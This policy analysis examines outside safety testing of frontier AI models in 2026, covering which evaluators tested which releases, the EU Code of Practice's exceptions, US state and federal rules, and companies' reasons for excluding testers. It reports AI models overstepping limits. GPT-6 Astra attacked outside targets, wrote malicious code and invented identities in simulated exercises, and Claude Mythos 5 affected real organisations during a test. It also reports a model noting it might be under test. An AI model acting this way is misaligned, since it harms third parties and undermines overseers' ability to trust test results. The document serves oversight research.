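Even an outside test on the same subject can fall short of a review. Before the release of Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks to help judge whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR said it did not intend to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that external testing was consistent with the company's own conclusion that the model was far from replacing its researchers. Both statements can be true, but a hurried reader could mistake the system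 card's statement for METR's approval of Anthropic's decision, which METR had not given.

### OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026

The two companies' autumn releases show how much outside testing can vary among models that all count as a "yes". The table includes two testers not mentioned earlier. Gray Swan tests how well AI systems resist attack, and Sequitur Research's evaluation simulates laboratory work. The last column lists tests that may have taken place before or after release.

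| Release | Date, 2026 | Outside tests before release | Other outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | METR (AI research) | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | UK AISI (alignment), Apollo Research (deception and sabotage), Gray Swan (hidden instructions), SecureBio (biology) | Irregular and UK AISI (cybersecurity) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | METR (AI research), Frontier Design | |
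| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | SecureBio (biology), Sequitur Research (laboratory automation) | UK AISI (cybersecurity) |

These lists show only the minimum amount of outside testing. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design only as examples of its external evaluators, so there may have been others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, reports outside testing by METR that is missing from METR's own list. METR's list is therefore incomplete, and the 25% for Opus models could be too low for the same reason.

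OpenAI's documentation is scattered too. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes Sequitur's evaluation of GPT-6.2 Astra, in which the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in simulation and plan how to check the results (quoted in Turner, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026). SecureBio published its account separately, two weeks after the model's release, as *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The report also mentions that SecureBio had assessed an earlier pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra.

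The tests of GPT-6 Astra differed widely in what they could establish. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Gray Swan used 1,810 known attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. An attacker given 15 attempts at each scenario would succeed an estimated 8.5% of the time, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison between the two models is useful, but it covers only known attacks.

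Apollo Research tested the model for deception and sabotage over three days. It did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour it found to be substantial evidence either way, partly because time was short and partly because the model so often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test. At the highest reasoning setting, the model did this in about half of the samples. Apollo's evaluation still has the same weight as any other in a count of outside evaluations.

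UK AISI's test found a problem that a similar test by OpenAI had not. OpenAI had given Astra nearly impossible cybersecurity exercises with a tempting but forbidden shortcut, and Astra never tried to use it. UK AISI also simulated a very difficult exercise, but made it look as though somebody had left internet access on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. In some of those runs, it wrote malicious code for an open-source project or invented identities to win the trust of the project's developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

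Astra could not reach any real systems and often considered that the setting might be simulated, so UK AISI could not tell how far the results would apply outside the test. Still, anyone who had seen only OpenAI's result would have had more confidence in the model's restraint. The strongest reason to care how often outsiders test is that they try things the developer did not think of, or did not try in the same way.

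Two outside evaluations of the same model can also leave different impressions. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded in every simulated network attack and every vulnerability task on average, but Irregular found that its abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, used a simulated company network that had been through a security review and had no deliberately planted way in. Both models got through it. The targets were different, so the results don't contradict each other, but a reader with only Irregular's assessment would have underestimated what GPT-6 Astra could do against a well-defended network.

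The table covers the two companies with the longest record of inviting METR, and the rest of the industry may not have done as much that autumn.

### Tests that leave no public trace

Some outside tests are missing from every count because nobody publishes them. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that certain evaluators prefer to keep their full findings private, citing some of the government testing by CAISI and UK AISI as an example. By the end of 2025, METR had published ten partnership reports, compared with UK AISI's 30 assessments. Some of the 30 may have covered open models, but the difference suggests that much testing happens without a detailed public report.

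Unpublished findings are more likely to cause a miscount when a company's entry is blank than when the company has named its testers. OpenAI named CAISI and UK AISI as testers of GPT-5.5, so the index could count the company correctly without knowing everything they had found. DeepSeek and Alibaba may have had more scrutiny than their entries suggest, because Chinese rules require security assessments before certain AI services launch, although the institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly addresses the risks of frontier AI.

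Public records can also make outside testing look earlier than it was. "Pre-deployment" normally means before public release, and the developer's own staff may have used the model for some time by then. OpenAI reported that outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 only after broad internal deployment. The entries for Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not specify which came first. Of the nine companies in the summer index, only Meta is on record as having outside tests completed before its own employees widely used its flagship model.

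## What obliges a company to involve outsiders, and the exceptions

The European Union's Code of Practice is the only set of rules in force in Europe or the United States that calls for outsiders to test the most capable AI models before release. Companies can decline to sign it, and it excuses signatories in two situations. California requires large developers to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, but a developer that involved none can comply by saying so. At the White House in September 2026, six companies promised to bring in outside auditors, but the auditors will check the companies' safety controls, and no law enforces the promise. Much of the testing counted so far therefore depended on companies' own policies.

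### Companies' own frameworks

Many leading developers publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities they look for in their models and what they will do if they find them. Each developer writes its own framework and can change it. Frameworks that mention outside testing tend to qualify it with phrases such as "as appropriate" or "when available and feasible".

The second phrase comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025. Under that version, OpenAI first decides whether a planned release warrants deeper testing of a dangerous ability. If it does, OpenAI will work with outside evaluators when they are available and the work is feasible. A company can have honest reasons for these conditions, since few organisations can run such tests and a firm promise could delay a release if an evaluator is busy. But OpenAI makes all of these judgements itself, and an outsider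 would struggle to show that it got one wrong.

Since January 2026, California has required large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A company whose framework promises an outside test of every flagship model now breaks the law if it skips one. This gives companies a reason to make vaguer promises, such as outside tests "as appropriate", which carry little legal risk.

Frameworks differ on audits too. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) records one that required regular independent security audits once a model reached a high level of capability. Another mentioned auditing only as an example of a possible safeguard, two did not mention internal or external audits, and some companies had no published framework. The audits required by the first framework cover how well the company protects its systems, not whether the model could help to make a weapon.

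### Who has to follow the EU Code, and when

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to evaluate them, but leaves open whether outsiders take part. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is more specific. It applies to models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations.

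The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. In a statement published with the full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years and asked the Commission to limit it to frontier models.

Signing the Code of Practice is optional. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that providers may show in other ways that they comply with the Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that covers outside evaluators.

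A signatory must complete a full risk assessment before it places a model on the EU market, and again if it has reason to think that a material change has undermined its case for the model's safety. Such a change might come from further training, new tools or more computing power for each answer. For its most capable models, the company must also send the Commission's AI Office an updated report at least every six months. A model is exempt from these updates if its abilities and behaviour have stayed the same, a more capable model will replace it within a month, or it is comparably safe to an earlier model.

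During development, the Code requires only lighter tests, which need not involve outsiders. A company can therefore use a new model internally for some time before the Code requires an outsider to examine it, unless the lighter tests give the company reason to begin the full assessment early.

### What the Code requires of an outside evaluation

As part of the full assessment, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test the model in addition to its own staff. The duty applies to each systemic risk separately. Every signatory has to consider at least four:

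- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

A company whose outside evaluator tests only for cyberattacks therefore hasn't met the duty for the other three. This duty is stricter than the standard in the *AI Safety Index*, which counted a company as tested if it had one outside tester in one field.

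The evaluators need significant expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and adequate information security. If they need confidential commercial information, they must agree to protect it. To count as independent, they must not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management, and must be free of its control when they draw conclusions. The definition does not specify how much paid work makes an evaluator financially dependent, so even a firm that earned half its income from one developer might argue that it was independent.

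The company must give outside evaluators the same kinds of resources that its own testing teams get. These include the model version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model, and, where appropriate, access to internal signals such as the model's activations (the values it computes while it works) and its written reasoning. Evaluators should also have relevant information on training data and earlier test results, enough computing power and engineering help, and adequate time. The Code gives 20 business days as an example. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and the model's replies without their express permission, because it could otherwise learn the test questions and train its next model to answer them.

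Many of these duties depend on the word "appropriate", as companies' frameworks do. Companies have no set definition to meet in their own frameworks, but the Code defines the word as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. A company that withholds a helpful-only version can therefore expect the AI Office to ask why the test did not need one.

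A second duty under the Code begins when the model goes on the market. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, to its written reasoning where available, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators can apply without an invitation, and signatories must publish their criteria for choosing among applicants. Signatories must not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules of conduct.

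### The exception for comparably safe models

A signatory does not need outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which the Code calls the safe reference model. For each risk, the new model must meet three conditions:

1. The company does not foresee any materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference model on every relevant light-weight benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor gains in ability that do not materially increase the risk.
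3. The company knows of no difference in design, abilities, behaviour or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is materially higher.

The exception makes sense for small updates. If a company corrects a model's grammar in Finnish, a month of outside testing for biological weapons risks would waste scarce evaluators' time. Companies would also struggle to release corrections quickly if each one required new outside tests.

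But the company runs the comparison itself and can use light-weight benchmarks. These are the least likely to detect the problems outsiders are useful for finding, such as GPT-6 Astra's attacks outside a simulated exercise, which OpenAI's own similar test had missed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes the exception as covering a model "already proven comparably safe". This overstates how strict the exception is, because equal scores and no known reason for concern fall well short of proof. The Code does call for a wide safety margin to allow for measurement errors and missing information.

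The reference model may never have had an outside test either. Models already on the market when the Code appeared in July 2025 can serve as references if the company knows enough about them and has no reasonable grounds to think their risks unacceptable. A newer model qualifies if it has been through the full assessment and the AI Office has its report, but the Code does not require outsiders to have taken part in that assessment. A company could therefore compare model B with model A, then model C with model B, and claim the exception each time. Each step might be small even if A and C differed considerably. The third condition should prevent this if the company notices the accumulated change, but no rule limits the number of steps or sets a date by which an outsider must do another evaluation.

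If a reference model later loses its status, perhaps because of a newly discovered danger, the company has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. The newer model may already have been on sale for a year by then.

### The exception for a failed search

The other exception applies when a company looks for qualified evaluators but cannot appoint any. It must start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. If it still cannot appoint any, it may assess the model without them, but must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

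Companies can use this exception where expertise is scarce. Established evaluators such as SecureBio, Irregular and METR cover biology, cybersecurity and loss of control, so a large developer would struggle to claim that nobody in those fields was qualified. The claim would be easier to believe for harmful manipulation, in which none of the three specialises. A qualified evaluator may also be fully booked or refuse the company's terms. The Code does not specify how good an offer the company must make before it can claim that its search failed.

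A company that searches for outside evaluators and finds none is excused only from the outside tests in the full assessment. It must still give evaluators access after the model goes on sale, unless the model falls under the exception for comparably safe models, which covers both duties.

A company that uses either exception must justify it in a report to the AI Office. A company that involved outsiders must include any available reports from them, as far as confidentiality allows, and explain why it chose those evaluators, what access they had and whether their findings influenced its decision to proceed. The AI Office normally receives the company's report by the time the model goes on sale.

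The public gets at most a summary of the report, which companies must publish only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information from the summary, and they need not publish one at all for a comparably safe model. If a system card mentions no outside tester, readers therefore cannot tell whether the company used an exception, complied with the Act in another way or failed in its duty.

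### How the EU enforces it

The obligations for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office could only engage with providers informally. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

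Under Article 92 of the Act, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents it has gathered are insufficient or it is investigating systemic risks. This power changes the position of outsiders the most, because those appointed can test a closed model that the developer would have preferred not to show. It also applies to companies that did not sign the Code, since it comes from the Act.

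The European Commission has so far emphasised cooperation. It describes technical compliance dialogues with providers as "a first tool of choice", and adds that in one important way nothing changed in August. An official also spoke of a "constructive dialogue" in Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Such meetings may well persuade a company to invite an evaluator it would otherwise have left out, but outsiders will find it hard to tell when that happens.

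Enforcement also depends on staff, because someone has to read each justification for not involving outsiders and know enough about the model to question it. In 2025 the experts who led the drafting wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, and urged it to recruit as UK AISI does, with higher pay and much faster hiring.

A company that skips an outside evaluation does not automatically break the Act, because the Code is only one way to comply, but it loses the easiest way to show that it has complied. The evidence from June 2026 gives little reason to think that signing the Code determines whether a company has outsiders test its models. Meta refused to sign but had outsiders test Muse Spark, while xAI signed the safety chapter but disclosed no outside tests of Grok 4.1. Both models came out before the AI Office could impose fines, so these cases do not show how companies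 will behave now that it can.

### State laws: disclosure and audit

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. It places heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company that trains a very capable model with fewer operations may therefore fall outside the law.

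A large developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. It must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and how much third-party evaluators were involved. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

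SB 53 does not require a company to use outside evaluators, so it needs no exceptions. A developer can comply by publicly reporting that it used none, but journalists, customers and rival companies can see that report, and a false statement would expose the developer to a penalty. This is better for the public in one respect than the EU Code, which lets a company give its reasons for leaving outsiders out to officials alone.

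A company can use the same document to comply with both sets of rules. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a draft written for an imaginary developer, draws mainly on the EU Code and to a lesser extent on SB 53 and existing company policies. It includes a section on independent external assessors. A company that already meets the EU's requirements has to do little more in California than make public what it has told the AI Office.

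New York's RAISE Act is also a disclosure law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it does not require companies to involve outsiders, but its disclosures can reveal when they haven't.

Illinois's SB 315 requires an annual independent audit from January 2028. This goes further than a disclosure law, which relies on the developer's description of what it did, because an auditor can compare that description with the developer's records. An audit could reveal, for instance, that a company reported a test as passed after leaving out the runs that went badly.

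How much such an audit achieves depends on the auditor's independence and access, and on whether the findings are published, as with the outside evaluations Seger and colleagues proposed. For example, an auditor who sees only the documents the company selects will not find the runs the company left out.

An annual audit is also too infrequent to test each model before release. At the pace of Anthropic's Opus releases in 2026, a yearly audit would cover most versions only after customers had them. The auditor could still find that the company had skipped a step it had promised, which might change how the company handled the next release.

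### Testing for the US government

The federal government also tests models through CAISI, which has voluntary agreements with individual companies and extended them in May 2026. The agreements make tests easier to arrange, but CAISI cannot use them to force a company to hand over a model.

In June 2026, President Trump added another route with Executive Order 14409. The order directs national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The National Security Agency decides which models meet the threshold for "covered frontier models", and the government then asks their developers for access before release. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the review is meant to give developers time to fix flaws.

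The government can have access for up to 30 days before release. An earlier version of the order allowed 90, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Accounts differ on which release is meant. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) refers to release to the public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which is more detailed, refers to the first release to "trusted partners", selected organisations that get a model early. On the second reading, the government would see a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected defenders received, before those defenders did.

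The Federation of American Scientists criticises the order because the same agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and no outside expert can catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money, check the evaluation standards, while the agencies keep the final decision. Outsiders also cannot check whether the government has asked for the right models, because the threshold is classified.

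The order gives CAISI no role, even though CAISI already tests models. A developer may therefore deal with CAISI under a separate agreement and with the security agencies under the order, and it can decline both. A spokesperson for the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent department, declined to answer questions from Axios' *AI+ Government* about CAISI's lack of a role.

### The White House Accord and its deadlines

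On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (The administration now uses "super intelligence" as its official term for AI.) Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

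1. The company monitors the abilities and alignment of its models during training and use, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

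The third layer can cover more than a test of one model, because an auditor who examines how a company monitors its models could find a weakness that affects every model it uses, including those it never sells. But a company could meet the commitment without letting any outsider measure what its next model can do. The auditor reports to the board committee, and the Accord's commitments do not include publishing the report.

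The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for AI safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

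The September text had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some when they met the administration's task force on 3 December. The White House published them the same day in a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" and announce how it will introduce technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have a board committee meet to review its compliance.

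Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, noted on 6 December that the pledges were still voluntary and that no date had been set for the auditors to finish. The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because a company has to hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards for the controls that the auditor will assess. An auditor who arrives early could help to improve those standards, but would then be judging a system that they had helped to design. Since the companies write the standards themselves, the six auditors may each check something different.

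Some of the companies may do more than this, since there are separate pledges to embed outside evaluators among their staff. But the deadlines only require a company to hire somebody, and it could meet the 31 December deadline just by signing a contract.

Federal legislation could make these promises enforceable. The Accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but only "over time". Copying the third layer into a bill would not be enough, because Congress would still have to decide what makes an auditor independent, which records and models the auditor may see, who may read the findings and what happens to a company that ignores them. Until it does, the federal government can ask companies to admit outsiders under the order and the Accord, but neither lets it punish a refusal.

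### An example: a modest update

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue sells a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The company has signed the EU Code and the Accord. After three weeks of further training, it releases an update that writes better customer letters. On a quick test of hacking skills, the old version scored 41% and the new one 41.5%, a difference within the margin of error. Its scores for the other systemic risks have not risen either.

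| Source of obligation | Must an outsider test the update? | Must the company say whether one did? |
|---|---|---|
| Company framework ("when available and feasible") | Only if the company decides that the release warrants it | Not unless the framework promises it |
| EU Code, if the change is not material | No | No |
| EU Code, if the company assesses it as a new model | No, if it is comparably safe | It must justify the exception to the AI Office |
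| California SB 53 | No | Yes, publicly, if the update is a substantial modification |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | It is a disclosure law like SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2028 | No, but an auditor examines the company every year | The annual audit is a separate duty |
| CAISI agreements and Executive Order 14409 | No, but the government may ask | No |
| White House Accord | No, but an auditor assesses the company's controls | No |

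None of these rules requires the company to have this update tested, and the public may never learn whether anyone outside the company tested it. That is probably the right result for an update that only improves letters.

Now suppose the score on the hacking test rises from 41% to 55%. The company can no longer claim the update is comparably safe with respect to cyberattacks. Under the EU Code, it must have an outsider test for that risk before the update goes on sale, unless it looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. It can still skip outside tests for biological weapons if nothing relevant to that risk has changed. In California, it would find it harder to deny that the modification was substantial, but it could still report that it had used no outside evaluators.

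An update is harder to judge if it leaves the scores unchanged but lets the model run programs unattended for a whole day. The quick test might give the model only ten minutes, which would miss what it could do in twenty-four hours. The Code lists access to additional tools among the changes that can call for a new assessment, so a careful company would not rely on the equal scores, but a less careful one might decide that the change was not material and tell nobody. If the AI Office noticed the update, it could question that decision and demand access to the model.

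## Why companies leave outsiders out

Outside testing has drawbacks for a company even when it goes well. Confidential material may leak, engineers have to support the testers, the findings may be embarrassing, a rival may release first, and the right evaluator may be busy. These drawbacks explain fairly well why companies limit what outsiders see, but not why some invite nobody. Meta and xAI both sell closed models, yet Meta named eight outside testers for Muse Spark and xAI disclosed none for Grok 4.1. In September 2026 the White House added another obstacle by asking OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them.

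### Leaks and trade secrets

Hurel and colleagues describe a stalemate in which developers restrict access because they worry about security, and evaluators then lack the information they need for a good test. Their study draws on 39 experts, some from the leading developers, so it is good evidence of what developers worry about, but it can't show how often that worry determines whether outsiders get access.

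Developers have a lot to protect. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars, and a thief who copies the weights avoids that cost. Design secrets are also valuable. The paper cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who learned a year's worth of improvements could match a model's performance using roughly a third of the computing.

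To protect a secret, developers may withhold information that looks harmless. For example, a language model picks each word from a list of probabilities. Evaluators who can see those probabilities need fewer repeated runs to get a reliable score, but outsiders can also use them to work out parts of the model's architecture.

Hurel and colleagues try to make such worries more specific with an access-risk matrix. It sets six types of access against seven risks and gives each combination an indicative severity rating. The risks are:

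- model theft
- capability reconstruction, or rebuilding a model's abilities from what the access reveals
- model manipulation
- jailbreaks and other ways round the safeguards
- accidental exposure of confidential material
- credential compromise, such as a stolen password
- access persistence, when an evaluator can still get in after the work is over

The table lists five kinds of access from the matrix and the main risks each would seem to create. These pairings follow from what the access exposes and are not RUSI's severity ratings.

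| Access | What an evaluator can do with it | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts | Measure abilities, attack safeguards | Jailbreaks, stolen credentials |
| Model internals | Look for causes of behaviour | Theft, reconstruction |
| Training data | Tell reasoning from memory | Exposure of private or copyrighted material |
| Evaluation data | Check the developer's own tests | Exposure of test questions |
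| Computing infrastructure | Run experiments on the developer's machines | Theft, manipulation, lingering access |

Fear of leaks is a weak reason to refuse an evaluator who would only send prompts to the ordinary version of a model, because that evaluator would learn little that a paying customer couldn't learn on release day. It is a better reason to be careful about sharing the weights or a version without safeguards, since a stolen login to that version would be useful to a criminal.

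Most of the remedies Hurel and colleagues propose are ordinary security practices. Evaluators should get only the access the test requires, for a limited time, and both developers and evaluators should plan as though somebody will break in. Some of these duties fall on the developer and others on the evaluator.

Outsiders may not be the weakest point in a company's security. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of UK AISI, said the AI companies' own security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. An evaluator with a login still gives a spy another way in, but a company that cites evaluators' security as a reason to exclude them should be able to show that its own is better.

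### The mutual privacy problem

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. Suppose a laboratory writes 200 difficult questions about viruses and sends them through an API to a closed model, which runs on the developer's computers. If the developer keeps the questions and trains its next model on them, that model may get all 200 right without being any better at answering other questions about viruses. A developer that wanted its model to look harmless could instead train it to fail those 200. Either way, the laboratory can no longer trust its test. In fields such as cybersecurity, the questions may also contain information that would be dangerous if it leaked.

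The laboratory could keep its questions private by running the model on its own machines, but then the developer would have to hand over the weights. The developer could protect the weights by running the test itself, but then it would have to see the questions. Bucknall and colleagues call this the mutual privacy problem, and define it in terms of sets of information:

- P_M is what the model's owner wants to hide from the evaluator.
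- R_E is what the evaluator needs from the owner.
- P_E is what the evaluator wants to hide from the owner.
- R_M is what the owner needs from the evaluator.

A privacy problem exists when either the model's owner or the evaluator needs to see something the other wants to hide. The problem is mutual when this is true of both. For example, an evaluator may need to see a model's internals, which the owner wants to hide. The owner may need to see the test questions, which the evaluator wants to hide, to check a bad result or make sure that nobody is misusing a version of the model without safeguards.

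Some of the overlaps between what evaluators need to know and what companies want to keep secret are easy to remove. Evaluators need to know that the version they tested is the one on sale, because a company could submit a cautious version for testing and sell one that complies with more requests. The company may not want to describe how the versions differ, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each one an arbitrary identification number, which would reveal nothing about how the model works. Outsiders would still need some way to verify that the company had numbered its versions honestly.

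Test questions are harder to deal with, and the evaluator may be the one who withholds them. The organisers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and did not use their fully hidden set. The EU Code forbids companies from storing or analysing evaluators' inputs without permission, but an evaluator can't easily check whether a company complies.

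Bucknall and colleagues look at cryptography and special hardware. In principle, the developer could load its model into a sealed part of a computer, the evaluator could load the questions, and only the score would come out. This would suit a fixed set of questions. It would help less with red teaming, in which a person reads each reply before choosing the next attack, or when the developer needs to see an example of a fault in order to fix it.

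The mutual privacy problem is a technical constraint that goodwill alone won't remove. It limits how well outsiders can test a model, but a company that cites it as a reason for no testing at all is overstating the problem. Evaluators can write new questions for each test, at some expense, and plenty of useful red teaming doesn't depend on secret questions.

### Staff time

Company staff have to create the evaluators' accounts, prepare a version without safeguards, explain how the model works, fix whatever breaks and read the draft report. Much of this is likely to fall to people who are also getting the model ready for release. Precautions against leaks add to the work, because someone must decide what each evaluator may see and cut off access afterwards.

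There is little direct evidence that a shortage of staff time reduces outside testing. It could explain the tight limits OpenAI set on the gpt-oss review, but so could a fixed launch date.

Hurel and colleagues recommend common terms and standard tiers of access, which would let a company reuse one arrangement with different evaluators. Even that may be a burden for a small developer, but a company with thousands of employees and billions of dollars in revenue can choose how much of its budget to spend on engineers who support outside testing.

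### Embarrassing or costly findings

Training data is the clearest case of legal risk. Bucknall and colleagues note that keeping the data secret can protect a company from copyright claims, and that the data may also contain private or inappropriate material. If an evaluator found whole novels in it, the novelists might use that finding as evidence in a lawsuit. The company therefore has a reason to refuse access even to evaluators who want the data for another purpose.

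Outside evaluators often want access to a model's training data to help them interpret its results. For example, GPT-4 once drew a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams, which looked impressive. It would be less impressive if the training data included many TikZ drawings of animals, but outsiders can't check that without the data.

Mozilla found that even companies that release their weights tend to disclose little about their training data. Fear of weight theft can't explain that, so legal and commercial worries about the data probably matter a good deal.

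A company could instead let an evaluator check whether a particular text is in the data without seeing the rest. Bucknall and colleagues think this could help identify copyright violations but would probably not be enough for a broad search for harmful material.

Companies also worry about their reputation, because a model without safeguards may produce appalling answers and news coverage may not mention that customers can't use that version. A test can also cause harm directly. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), UK AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with its cyber safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.

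A company might well hesitate to invite testers after that, but testing can be made safer. UK AISI no longer turns on internet access by default. When it tested GPT-6 Astra, it used other language models to simulate the model's entire environment, so no action could reach a real system.

*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that Astra attacked targets outside its task more often than two earlier OpenAI models. AISI later tested GPT-6.2 Astra, again without the cyber safeguards, so OpenAI evidently didn't treat an unwelcome result as a reason to end the arrangement. Fear of embarrassment is the least persuasive reason for keeping evaluators out, because finding embarrassing problems is a large part of their job.

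### Release dates

The EU Code gives 20 business days, or four weeks, as an example of adequate time for an outside evaluation. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 six weeks after Opus 4.7. If outsiders had to start with a finished model and report before its launch, a four-week evaluation would take up two thirds of that interval, and a competitor might release a better model in the meantime. To avoid the delay, a company may shorten the test, hand over an unfinished checkpoint or launch before the results arrive.

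OpenAI launched GPT-4 before ARC had tested the final version. Apollo Research's tests of GPT-6 Astra were inconclusive partly because time was short. Hurel and colleagues also think that commercial pressure and the pace of development can leave well-meaning developers with blind spots in their own tests.

A company that acts alone is under real pressure, because a delay hurts it and not its rivals. A rule that bound all of them would remove most of that disadvantage, which is a good argument for legal duties over voluntary promises. But companies choose their own launch dates. They can also let outsiders start testing a checkpoint while other preparations continue, and keep the last week for repeating the important tests on the final version. This takes some money and a lot of planning, but it doesn't necessarily delay the launch by four weeks.

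### Too few evaluators

Companies also tend to need the same few specialist evaluators at the same time. For example, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna all came out on 22 September 2026 (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). An evaluator with one team in the relevant field could not have given each model its full attention in the weeks before.

Expensive tests further limit the choice of evaluators, which is why OpenAI did not have the gpt-oss reviewers repeat its experiments. Developers could lend computing power, book evaluators months ahead or jointly fund a pool of red-teamers, as Seger and colleagues proposed in 2023. The pool would need funding between releases too, because red-teamers can easily find other work.

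The shortage of evaluators can explain why a company has an outside test in biology but none in manipulation, or why a good evaluator turns it down one month, but not easily why a company has no outside evaluators at all. Meta and three other companies in the summer *AI Safety Index* each found an outside evaluator. xAI could have approached the same organisations, and may have done so without disclosing it. Alibaba is a less fair comparison, because a Chinese company may have trouble working with evaluators that also advise the American or British government.

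### The American request of September 2026

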